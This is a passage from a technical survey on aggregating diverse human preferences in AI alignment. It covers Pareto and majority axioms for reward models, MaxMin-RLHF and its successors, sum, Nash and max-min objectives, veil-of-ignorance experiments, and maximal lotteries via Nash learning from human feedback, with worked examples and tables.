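Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the rewards restores pairwise majority consistency. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves, using an example with nine responses and five voters, that no linear rule that uses only the majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality. Eight responses lie at 1 and −1 on each of four axes, and the ninth lies at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). A majority prefers the ninth to each of the others, but no linear reward can put it first. Its reward is at most four-fifths of the largest weight's absolute value, while one of the responses on that weight's axis has a reward equal to that absolute value. The rule must therefore rank some other response above the ninth. Whichever response that is, there are five voters who produce the same majorities and unanimously prefer the ninth to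 it. Because the rule uses only the majorities, it returns the same ranking for these voters as for others who produce those majorities but disagree about the pair.

Ge and colleagues therefore modify the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, by discarding every direction that would reverse a unanimous preference. Among the responses that some remaining direction can rank first, their rule puts first the one with the most majority wins. It then fills each lower place in turn the same way. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and it ranks first any response that more than half of voters put first.

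The rule has several drawbacks. It can produce the same ranking for two separate groups of voters but a different one when their votes are pooled. It determines only the order of the rewards, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. It also assumes that each voter's ranking is linear, so it returns no ranking if voters agree on preferences that no direction can satisfy together.

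Rawat tested this rule against ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting on the six responses above, with the same groups of 60% and 40%. The simulation collected between 5 and 2,000 noisy answers on each pair and repeated each setting thirty times. As the number of answers grew, the share of runs in which the Bradley-Terry model violated each requirement rose to 100%. With few answers, chance sometimes produced a θ that ranked C′ correctly. More answers of the same kind reduced the effect of chance and brought θ closer to its best fit, which ranks C′ incorrectly.

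The Copeland-based rule satisfied pairwise majority consistency in every run with 100 or more answers per pair. It never violated Pareto optimality, because it enforces unanimous preferences as fixed constraints. But a developer could not have discovered the unanimous preference for C′ over C from a handful of answers, since at the simulation's noise level a voter would choose C′ only about 62% of the time. Satisfying the requirements corrected the lower part of the ranking but did not help the 40% who lost, because both methods ranked A first and A is worth −2 to them.

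### What the requirements cost

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear reward but add a separate correction, called slack, to each response's score. They look for the smallest total slack that makes the preferred response score higher by some minimum margin in every unanimous and majority preference. If the majority preferences form cycles, their method drops enough of them to break the cycles, but never drops a unanimous one. A solution always exists, even when the Copeland-based rule returns nothing.

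The size of the slack means little without the margin, because a developer can make the slack look small by choosing a tiny margin. Slack alone can produce any ranking of four responses with corrections of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 times the margin, whose absolute values add up to four margins. For m responses, the total needed is at most about m²/4 margins, and at least half of that in the worst cases.

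A larger problem is that new responses have no slack, so developers can score them only with the linear part of the reward. The θ that needs the least slack may rank many pairs wrongly on its own. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, four responses have a single feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The only voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. With a margin of 1, the least total slack is 3.03, but this θ is negative and reverses four of the six pairs. They therefore add a penalty for pairs that θ fails to separate correctly by itself. With a strong enough penalty, θ becomes positive and reverses only two pairs, while the slack rises to 4.95.

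They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups of people to deliberate over. For each question, five people had ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 questions at a time and represented each of the 2,000 statements by 768 features. The table shows how often the linear part of each reward contradicted the participants.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
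|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The Bradley-Terry figures show that reversals of unanimous preferences occur outside constructed examples, though rarely. The gap in the last column is less informative, because Nasipuri and colleagues' methods aim to match majorities, while the Bradley-Terry model also tries to reflect how large each majority is. All the figures are for the statements used to fit the rewards, and with 768 weights for 2,000 statements, a method can match those closely without doing as well on new ones.

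### How far this reaches real reward models

Developers usually train the whole reward model, so the embedding can change along with θ. Training could then move C′ so that the model ranks it correctly. The theorems for linear rewards do not cover this case, and for transformers there is so far only the conjecture. Real annotators' preferences are also unlikely to follow a single direction in the embedding. A linear reward can misrank more responses when preferences are more complicated, so the problem remains, but the remedies that assume linear voters may not work.

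Unanimity is rare when many people vote. If each annotator has a 95% chance of preferring A to B, five annotators all choose A 77% of the time, but a hundred do so only 0.6% of the time. In the Habermas Machine data, the overall error rates imply that all five participants agreed on about a quarter of the pairs. With hundreds of annotators, Pareto optimality would almost never apply. But if one voter in a hundred preferred C to C′, the reward model in the example would still overrule the other 99, even though it would no longer violate Pareto optimality.

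Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the voters are written principles, as in constitutional AI. A developer might use three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Even if each principle favoured one of two responses at random, all three would agree a quarter of the time. A violation of Pareto optimality would then mean that the reward model gives a higher score to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful. When Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, it reported that its models were less harmful than RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness. That result compares whole models, so reversals could still occur on individual pairs of responses.

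Reversals are also easier to find when the voters are principles. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a language model can easily judge the same pair of responses against each principle. A developer could do this for a large sample of pairs and count how often the reward model contradicts a unanimous verdict.

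## Training for the worst-off group

A reward model can match every unanimous preference and still favour the larger group whenever annotators disagree. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model for whichever group of annotators it currently serves worst. The method applies maximin to groups rather than individuals and uses reward-model scores in place of well-being.

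### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method begins by sorting annotators by their answers, so nobody has to state their age or nationality. Developers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. Each annotator goes into the group whose reward model gives their recorded answers the highest combined probability. If one model gives a woman's three answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, she goes into the first group, because the probabilities multiply to 0.50 under the first model and 0.18 under the second. Developers then train each reward model on its own group's comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They repeat the sorting and training until the groups stop changing.

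The language model then generates responses to a sample of prompts, and each group's reward model scores them. The group with the lowest average score counts as the worst off, and one round of reinforcement learning raises that group's score. The next round starts by looking for the lowest group again. In symbols, training looks for the policy π (the language model's way of responding) that maximises

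min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_u(x, y) is group u's reward for response y to prompt x, and the last term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Because the expected reward averages over prompts, a group that gets poor answers about religion can make up for it with good answers about cooking.

The lowest of several scores is also their smallest possible weighted average. *MPO* (2025) points out that this connects max-min training to training on a weighted sum of rewards. A developer who uses a weighted sum fixes the weights beforehand, whereas max-min training keeps moving all the weight to whichever group is doing worst.

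### Experiments with two groups

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model, with film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on one pooled reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because these two preferences are compatible, the test shows that the method can find a response both groups like, but not how it handles a conflict in which one group has to lose.

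A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating annotators who had different preferences. The sorting step put all the simulated users in the right groups after four iterations. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's answers correctly. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

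The next table shows the share of responses that GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred to those of the untrained Tulu2-7B. In the last column, group A is ten times as large as group B.

| Dataset and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| P1, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
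| P2, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| P3, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF scores 10 to 15 points higher than the last column for group B, and no lower for group A. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe training their method on an even mix of users, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The gains there range from 0.8 to 8 points, and with only 50 test prompts, chance could account for most of them. The experiment is good evidence against pooling unequal groups, but weaker evidence for max-min training in particular.

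### When the worst-off group is small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served both groups roughly equally only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Although the max-min objective ignores group size, a small group provides few comparisons, so its reward model is inaccurate, and training then raises a score that only loosely tracks what the group wants.

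Their remedy is a reward model that reduces a response's features to a small number of traits, which it learns from all the annotators together. Each group has its own weights for these traits. With 4,000 features and ten traits, a small group's comparisons have to determine ten weights instead of 4,000. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and short dialogues, and report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's, with the clearest advantage for small minorities. The approach relies on the groups sharing traits. If a minority cares about something that nobody else cares about, the model still has to learn that trait from the minority's few comparisons.

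Other successors deal with the training itself. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the starting model tends to overfit to majority behaviour, so the penalty for drifting away from that model pulls every group's responses towards the majority's. It therefore uses separate starting models for majority and minority users. MaxMin-RLHF also needs several reward models and has to balance competing objectives throughout training, which adds computation and instability. *MPO* addresses both problems by combining language models already trained for different preferences.

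### The sum, the product and the minimum

Max-min is one of several ways to combine the groups' rewards once a developer has learned them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares three. The utilitarian objective maximises the average of the groups' values. The egalitarian objective maximises the lowest value, so it is the max-min rule, without leximin's tie-breaking. The Nash objective maximises the product of the values, which favours a high total but heavily penalises leaving any group with very little.

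Zhong and colleagues use an example with two groups of equal size to show why pooling loses information. One group values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other values them at 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so a single reward model cannot identify B as a compromise. If rewards are learned separately for each group, B has the highest product and the highest minimum, although all three responses have the same sum, 1.

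They also prove the same upper bound, up to constants, on the loss from limited data under all three objectives. Judging by this bound alone, the choice between objectives depends on values, not on how much feedback a developer can collect. They did not train a language model, but ran a supporting simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible responses to each prompt. More data shrank the error of their Nash method, while methods that pooled the parties kept a large error even with thousands of comparisons per party.

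The three objectives can each select a different response. Suppose one group makes up 90% of users and the other 10%. The numbers measure how well off each response leaves a member of each group.

| Response | 90% group | 10% group | Average per person | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **9.1** | 7.9 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | **8.3** | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | **6** |

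The average counts every person once, so it picks the same response as the utilitarian sum. The Nash product raises each group's value to the power of its share and multiplies the results, which equals multiplying all n people's values together and taking the nth root. For B, this is 9^0.9 × 4^0.1 ≈ 8.3. The sum selects A, the Nash product selects B and max-min selects C.

Now keep the values and change only the size of the smaller group.

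| Share of the second group | Sum | Nash product | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A | A | C |
| 10% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | B | C |
| 55% | B | C | C |
| 70% | C | C | C |

The option with the highest sum changes from A to B when the second group reaches 25%, and from B to C at 60%. With the Nash product, these changes happen at about 7% and 50%. Max-min always selects C, even if the second group is one person in a million.

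If the second group has ten members, the option with the highest sum changes from C to B once the first group has seven members, and from B to A once it has 31. The max-min choice stays the same however large the first group is, like the choice of the Osnabrück students who always helped the handicapped person.

Max-min does not take group size into account, so its result depends heavily on how finely developers divide the annotators. If they add one more group, it may consist of a handful of people with unusual preferences, who then determine the outcome for everyone. A sum over groups can have a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues give every party the same weight regardless of its size, and acknowledge that this is a moral choice. In the example with 90% and 10%, equal weights would make the sum select B, as if each group were half of the population.

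### Which group is worst off?

These calculations assume that a score of 6 means the same for both groups. Pairwise comparisons cannot establish this, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to all of one group's scores for a prompt doesn't change the choices the model predicts, so the annotators' answers fit equally well whether the scores show the group as badly off or thriving.

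The next table changes the scores of the 10% group in the example and leaves everything else alone.

| Scores of the 10% group | Sum | Nash product | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 6 (as before) | A | B | C |
| 7, 10, 12 (6 added) | A | A | B |
| 10, 40, 60 (multiplied by 10) | B | B | A |

Adding 6 doesn't change which response the sum selects, because it raises every response's total equally. But it moves the max-min choice from C to B, and adding 9 would move it to A, the larger group's favourite. Multiplying by 10 changes the choice under the sum and max-min, but not under the Nash product. Max-min therefore depends on both the zero point and the scale of each party's scores. Zhong and colleagues note that, within the family of objectives they consider, only the sum is unaffected by the zero point and only the Nash product is unaffected by the scale.

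The data determine the scale of the scores, since multiplying the scores by 10 would make the predicted choices far more certain. However, as in the driverless-car model, the scale reflects how consistently people answer, not how much the outcome matters to them.

The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm compares the groups' raw scores, so the starting values and training of each reward model partly determine which group counts as worst off. If one group's scores happen to be much lower than the other's, that group stays at the bottom in every round, and the method becomes ordinary RLHF for that group alone. In the film-review experiment, the true rewards measured positive sentiment and brevity, which have no common unit. The win rates in the larger experiment don't depend on the missing constant, because GPT-4 judged each group's preferences separately. They can show that both groups gained, but not that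 the algorithm correctly identified the worse-off group.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their model, the group with the minimum reward is the one with the highest entropy, which roughly means the one whose scores spread probability most evenly over the possible responses. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores does not change this spread, so the result can hold only if something other than the comparisons has already fixed the constant. It is also doubtful that such a group is badly off, since its members may just not mind which response they get.

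### Four ways to fix the scores

The simplest repair is to add the same constant to every group's scores. Zhong and colleagues calculate each party's reward from a response's features and add a fixed number, C₀, large enough to keep every value positive. They warn that a different C₀ may lead to a different best policy. In the example, the Nash product would select A instead of B if both groups' scores rose by 6. Max-min would still make the same choice, because adding the same number to every group's score leaves the lowest group lowest.

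Max-min depends instead on the assumption that the same constant can be added to every group's reward. When the reward is linear, this assumption is implicit in the features. Adding the same vector to every response's features would leave all comparisons unchanged, but it would raise the scores of groups that value that direction and lower the scores of groups that dislike it. Max-min with a linear reward therefore assumes that the embedding's zero point is equally good for all groups, and developers have no obvious reason to believe this.

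Another repair measures how much each group gains over a reference outcome. Zhong and colleagues describe the version of the Nash product used in bargaining theory, which measures gains over what each party gets if they fail to agree. For a language model, a natural reference would be the starting model's responses. Suppose these give the larger group 5 and the smaller group 0. The gains are then 5 and 1 for A, 4 and 4 for B, and 1 and 6 for C, so max-min applied to gains selects B instead of C. Measuring gains cancels out the added constants, but it also removes the larger group's initial advantage of 5 points. If starting models already favour the majority, as the work on minority-aware training suggests, this repair ignores the disadvantage that max-min is supposed to correct.

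Developers could also rescale each group's scores so that its favourite response gets 1 and its least favourite gets 0, as in Zhong and colleagues' example with two equal groups. This assumes that every group has the same amount at stake in each prompt. It also makes the result depend on which responses are in the sample. In the example with the 90% group, the larger group's rescaled scores for A, B and C are 1, 0.75 and 0, and the smaller group's are 0, 0.6 and 1, so max-min selects B. Adding a response worth −2 to the larger group and 1 to the smaller before rescaling changes the larger group's scores for A, B and C to 1, 0.92 and 0.67. The smaller group's scores don't change, so max-min selects C.

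A widely used training method judges each response relative to others generated in the same batch. If the batch mixes users with different preferences, this biases training towards the dominant ones. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) instead normalise each reward against the past rewards of the same preference group. This keeps a minority's signal from disappearing, as intended, but it would be a poor way to find the worst-off group, because if a group had always received bad responses, its low rewards would be normal for that group.

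None of these repairs provides the level comparison that respondents had in the Osnabrück questionnaires. Developers would need something similar, such as evidence of how much a bad answer harms members of each group, and somebody would have to judge that evidence.

### Choosing a rule from behind a veil of ignorance

People can also say which rule they want an AI system to follow. Rawls proposed that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants, and analysed data from 2,101 of them (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023).

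Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and was promised a larger bonus for a larger harvest. The other three members were computer-controlled, although participants in four of the studies believed they were human. An AI assistant would help with the harvest, and the participant chose the principle it would follow, which was either to collect trees for the players "who are most disadvantaged at the start of the round" or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields. Weidinger and colleagues call the first principle prioritarian, but they describe it as maximising the minimum outcome, so it is closer to maximin. Some participants knew their field when they chose, while others chose behind the veil of ignorance, without knowing it.

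| Study | What differed | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, veil relative to no veil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 9.3 times |
| 2 | Larger sample | 2.6 times |
| 3 | Participants moved an avatar and harvested in real time | 2.2 times |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant difference |

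Behind the veil, a majority chose to help the worst-off. Participants then learned their new position and said which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some who had first chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Of those who had first chosen the largest total harvest, only 29% and 33%, respectively, kept that choice once it no longer benefited them.

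Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness influences choices behind the veil more than fear of ending up in a bad position does. In the first study, whether a participant mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in these choices, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. But participants explained their choice after making it, and somebody who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. In the fifth study, which was about as large as the first, the veil had no clear effect without the word "disadvantaged", which gives some reason to think that the wording also contributed.

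The experiments provide little evidence about max-min training for a small minority, because the worst-off were never a small minority in them. In the avatar version, the assistant helped either the two less advantaged positions or the two more advantaged ones, and Weidinger and colleagues report no study that varied these numbers. A participant who would help two people over two others might choose differently if there were eighteen people in the dense fields.

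### Judgements of the best compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared the utilitarian sum with the Nash product. They told participants in the United States that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people. The proposals would reduce waiting times, travel times or costs, or lengthen lives. In one scenario, the first proposal saves the groups $51, $1 and $1 per medical visit, the second saves them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saves each group $51. The second proposal has the highest sum (203, against 153 for the third), but the third has the highest Nash product.

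Participants chose the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers, while others also saw bar charts, three-dimensional boxes whose volume matched the Nash product, or both. Each condition had 102 participants. The last column comes from other scenarios, in which the two rules favour the same proposal.

| Visual aid | Chose the Nash product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the proposal both rules favour |
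|---|---|---|---|
| Bar charts | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Boxes | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

People preferred the Nash product most strongly when they saw bar charts, even though the proposal with the highest sum covers the largest area in those charts, so the pictures alone don't explain the preference. Without pictures, people had trouble with the numbers, and only 42% chose the proposal that both rules favour, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

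These scenarios used only the outcomes 1, 51 and 101. With three equal groups, the sum and the product then give strictly opposite rankings only when the choice is between 101 for two groups and 1 for the third, or 51 for all three. Max-min also selects 51 for everyone, as would anyone who looks for the row where the numbers match, which many of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents seem to have done. This may be why participants without pictures found the Nash product's proposal more often than the one that both rules select.

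Moore and colleagues found the same trend when they drew the outcomes at random between 1 and 101. They also report that participants strongly preferred the Nash product's choices to those of a rule that maximises the minimum. That comparison is better evidence, because it must come from scenarios with other numbers. Even so, the Nash product's choices depend on where zero is set. If every outcome were 100 higher, the product would be larger for 201, 201 and 101 than for 151 for each group, and the same answers would be evidence against the Nash product.

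The choice of rule matters more often in some datasets than in others. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing datasets. The rules gave different answers in 0.7% of cases from Moral Machine, the website with the driverless-car dilemmas, and in 15% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists values for and against an action and weighs them.

Moore and colleagues kept the groups the same size and suggest varying it in future work. In the scenarios with 1, 51 and 101, the unequal proposal always gave 66 people 50 more each and 33 people 50 less. The rules would respond differently if more groups stood to gain. The sum already favours the unequal proposal when two groups gain, the Nash product would favour it from six, and max-min never would.

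## Maximal lotteries and consistency when groups are merged

Voting rules avoid the problem of comparing scores between groups, but some choose answer A for each of two groups of annotators and then reject it when the groups merge. Social choice theorists call the requirement that prevents this "reinforcement". Because options can tie, it requires that if two groups have no members in common and at least one option wins in both, the winners in the merged group are exactly the options that won in both.

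### Adding two groups' votes together

The Borda count satisfies reinforcement because points are added across groups, so an option with the most points in each group also has the most in total. The same holds for every scoring rule, a rule that gives a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking. The mathematician Peyton Young proved a converse in 1975, showing that a rule must be a scoring rule if it treats voters alike, treats options alike, satisfies reinforcement and lets a large enough group outweigh a small one.

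No scoring rule always picks the Condorcet winner, so developers can't use one to get both this property and consistency when groups are merged. The table shows how the two properties conflict. In Group 1, two voters hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. In Group 2, three voters rank the options ACB and two rank them CAB.

| Group | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
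| Group 1 (6 voters) | 4–2 | 4–2 | 2–4 |
| Group 2 (5 voters) | 5–0 | 0–5 | 3–2 |
| Merged (11 voters) | 9–2 | 4–7 | 5–6 |

The cycle in group 1 is symmetrical, so a rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally must produce a three-way tie. In group 2, A is the Condorcet winner, so A is the only option that wins in both groups, and reinforcement requires it to win overall. But C is the Condorcet winner of the merged group. The Borda count picks A, with 14 points to C's 13.

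The conflict can arise even without ties. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in a cycle, can choose A outright in each of two groups but reject it when they merge. In the first group, five voters rank the options ABC, four BCA and four CAB. A beats B and B beats C by 9 to 4, while C beats A by only 8 to 5, so ranked pairs chooses A. In the second group, four voters rank them ACB and three CAB, which makes A the Condorcet winner. When the groups merge, C beats both A and B by 11 to 9, so ranked pairs chooses C.

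### Choosing at random

A lottery over responses avoids this conflict. Write M(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. To compare two lotteries p and q, draw one response from each and take the average margin between them. A maximal lottery is a lottery p that never does worse than even:

sum of p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z) over all y and z ≥ 0, for every lottery q.

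Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with the idea of maximal lotteries and Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and there is only one except when there are certain kinds of exact ties.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always selects it. In the earlier example, 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by a margin of 0.10, so a lottery that gives any weight to B or C loses to one that always returns A.

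In a three-way cycle, suppose A beats B by a margin of a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c. The maximal lottery gives each option a chance proportional to the margin between the other two, so the chances of A, B and C are in the ratio b : c : a. With three voters and equal margins, each option gets a third. In the example with 23 voters, for which the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each picked a different winner, a, b and c are 1, 3 and 7 votes, so the lottery gives A 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. On average, this lottery ties with A, because it has a 7/11 chance of picking B, which loses to A by 1 vote, and a 1/11 chance of picking C, which beats A by 7. It also ties with B and C on average.

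Maximal lotteries satisfy reinforcement because the merged group's margins are the sums of the two groups' margins, as with Borda points. If no lottery beats a lottery p in either group, none can beat it in the merged group. The 11 voters above no longer cause a conflict, because group 1's only maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third and group 2's always selects A. Since the two groups support different outcomes, reinforcement places no requirement on the merged group. Randomising therefore avoids the conflict partly by making the requirement apply less often.

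Felix Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved a stronger result in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2016). They combined reinforcement with a requirement about clones, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other. The rule must give a set of clones the same total chance of being chosen as it would give a single option in their place, and must divide that chance among them as if they were the only options. No rule without randomness satisfies both requirements. Among random rules that meet some basic conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences, only maximal lotteries do.

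The condition on how clones divide their chance rules out the simple method of picking a random voter's favourite. Suppose 60% of voters rank three options A, C, B and 40% rank them B, C, A. B and C are clones. Picking a random voter's favourite gives A a 60% chance, B a 40% chance and C no chance, although a majority prefers C to B.

Robustness to clones does not extend to near-copies, which are more common in language-model output. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. The developers then add B′, a paraphrase of B that 50.1% prefer to A, while 50.1% prefer B to B′. Because the three responses now form a cycle with equal margins, A's probability drops to a third. The weighted Bradley-Terry method for near-duplicates prevents such jumps in the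 rewards, but like the Borda count, it can disagree with majorities.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Computing a maximal lottery directly requires a list of options, and a language model can produce far too many responses to list. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that does not need the list. Developers first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. Because the model scores pairs instead of single responses, it can represent a preference cycle.

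Training is then a game between two policies, or ways of responding. Each generates a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. The method looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

An opponent can always hold π to a 50% win rate by copying it, so the solution is a policy that no other policy beats. If there are no ties, P(y ≻ z) equals ½ + M(y, z)/2, so a policy that guarantees at least 50% also guarantees an average margin of at least zero, which makes it a maximal lottery. In practice, developers approximate this solution by self-play, training the model against responses from its own current or earlier versions.

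In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this equivalence and extend it to cases where people are indifferent, which the payoff should count as half a preference. Ordinary comparison data already does this if indifferent annotators pick each response with equal probability. Annotators who tend to pick the first response would bias the data, so developers should randomise the order.

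They also trained Gemma 2 2B, an open language model with about two billion parameters, using standard RLHF for one copy and self-play for another. The prompt was to name a favourite colour out of red, blue and green, and simulated annotators supplied 2,048 comparisons for each population.

| Simulated annotators | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 40% rank red, green, blue; 60% rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
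| The same annotators, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle | Always green | About a third each |

RLHF followed the Borda count in the first case and arbitrarily settled on one colour in the third. The experiment confirms that training can reach the outcomes the theory predicts, but it used only one prompt with one-word answers, so it does not test how well a preference model generalises.

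Maura-Rivero and colleagues also conclude from the first two rows that self-play keeps irrelevant alternatives from affecting the result. That is true when a Condorcet winner exists, as in those rows, but not in the cycle. There, red and blue are equally likely to be chosen, even though two of the three groups prefer red to blue. If the developers removed green, red would always be chosen.

### What the penalty changes

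Developers normally add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as they do in RLHF. Each player's payoff then falls by τ times its own divergence from that model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this game has exactly one equilibrium. But that equilibrium is no longer a maximal lottery and may not even favour the Condorcet winner.

At the equilibrium, the probability of each response y is its starting probability multiplied by e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response from the trained policy π. The next table applies this formula to the 55% and the 45%, assuming all three responses start out equally likely.

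| Strength of penalty (τ) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 29% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | Under 1% |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B is more likely than A when τ exceeds about 0.18. A strong penalty keeps the opponent close to the starting model, so the opponent still produces C fairly often, and everyone prefers B to C. The method then rewards a good average result against the starting model's responses, much as the Borda count does. Developers who choose Nash learning because they want the majority's favourite therefore need a weak penalty, which protects less against drift.

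### How much well-being can be lost

A maximal lottery depends on how many people prefer a response, but not on how strongly they prefer it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss as distortion, which compares the highest average reward people could have had with the average they get from the chosen policy, in the worst case consistent with their comparisons.

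Let r assign each annotator a reward between 0 and 1 for each response, and let W_r(π) be the average reward under policy π. If P stands for the observed preference shares, then

Dist(π; P) = the largest value of [max over π′ of W_r(π′)] / W_r(π),

where r ranges over all rewards that could have produced P. A distortion of 1 means no loss. A distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of what was possible.

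The analysis assumes that an annotator prefers y to z with probability σ(η(r(y) − r(z))), where r is that annotator's own reward and η measures how decisively people respond to a difference in reward. If η is 10 and the rewards differ by 0.1, the annotator prefers the response with the higher reward 73% of the time. The bounds below, which Halpern and colleagues restate, hold approximately when η is large.

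| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per annotator | At least η/2 |
| Nash learning without a penalty | At most η/2 |
| RLHF without a penalty | At least η, and at most a constant times η² |

Nash learning thus has the best possible guarantee, and RLHF's worst case is at least twice as bad. When training penalizes drift from the starting model, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy that drifts no further. Gölz and colleagues find that RLHF can then be exponentially worse. RLHF's distortion is unbounded if developers do not draw the responses being compared independently from one distribution.

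A small example shows where η/2 comes from. Suppose η is 10. For 2% of people, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, while for the other 98%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.0042. The 2% almost always choose A, while the others barely notice a difference and choose B about 51% of the time. B therefore wins by 50.03% to 49.97%, so the maximal lottery always selects it. B gives an average reward of 0.0041, whereas A would have given 0.02, nearly five times as much.

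Even the best possible guarantee is therefore weak. The limit comes from the data, since one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong, opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell such populations apart, under mild assumptions about how preferences depend on a response's features. The time someone takes to answer may also indicate how strong their preference is.

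Distortion also rests on an ethical assumption. It puts everyone's rewards on the same scale from 0 to 1 and uses the same η for all, which implies that a person who wavers has little at stake. That inference is as doubtful here as it was for the driverless-car votes.

### Different answers to the same question

A lottery means that two people who ask the same question may get different answers purely by chance. This is most troubling when the answer matters, such as when it decides who gets a benefit. A lottery changes less for chatbots, which usually generate responses at random already. A maximal lottery randomises only when majorities conflict or tie. If annotators agree about a fact, the accurate answer is the Condorcet winner and everyone receives it.

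Several answers may also be good enough. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two annotators accepted more than one response. Most users would then lose little from variety, though these figures do not show that the responses in a majority cycle are the acceptable ones. Developers who want equal treatment could draw once for each question and give everybody the same response. The lottery would still be fair between responses before the draw, but users would no longer receive varied answers.

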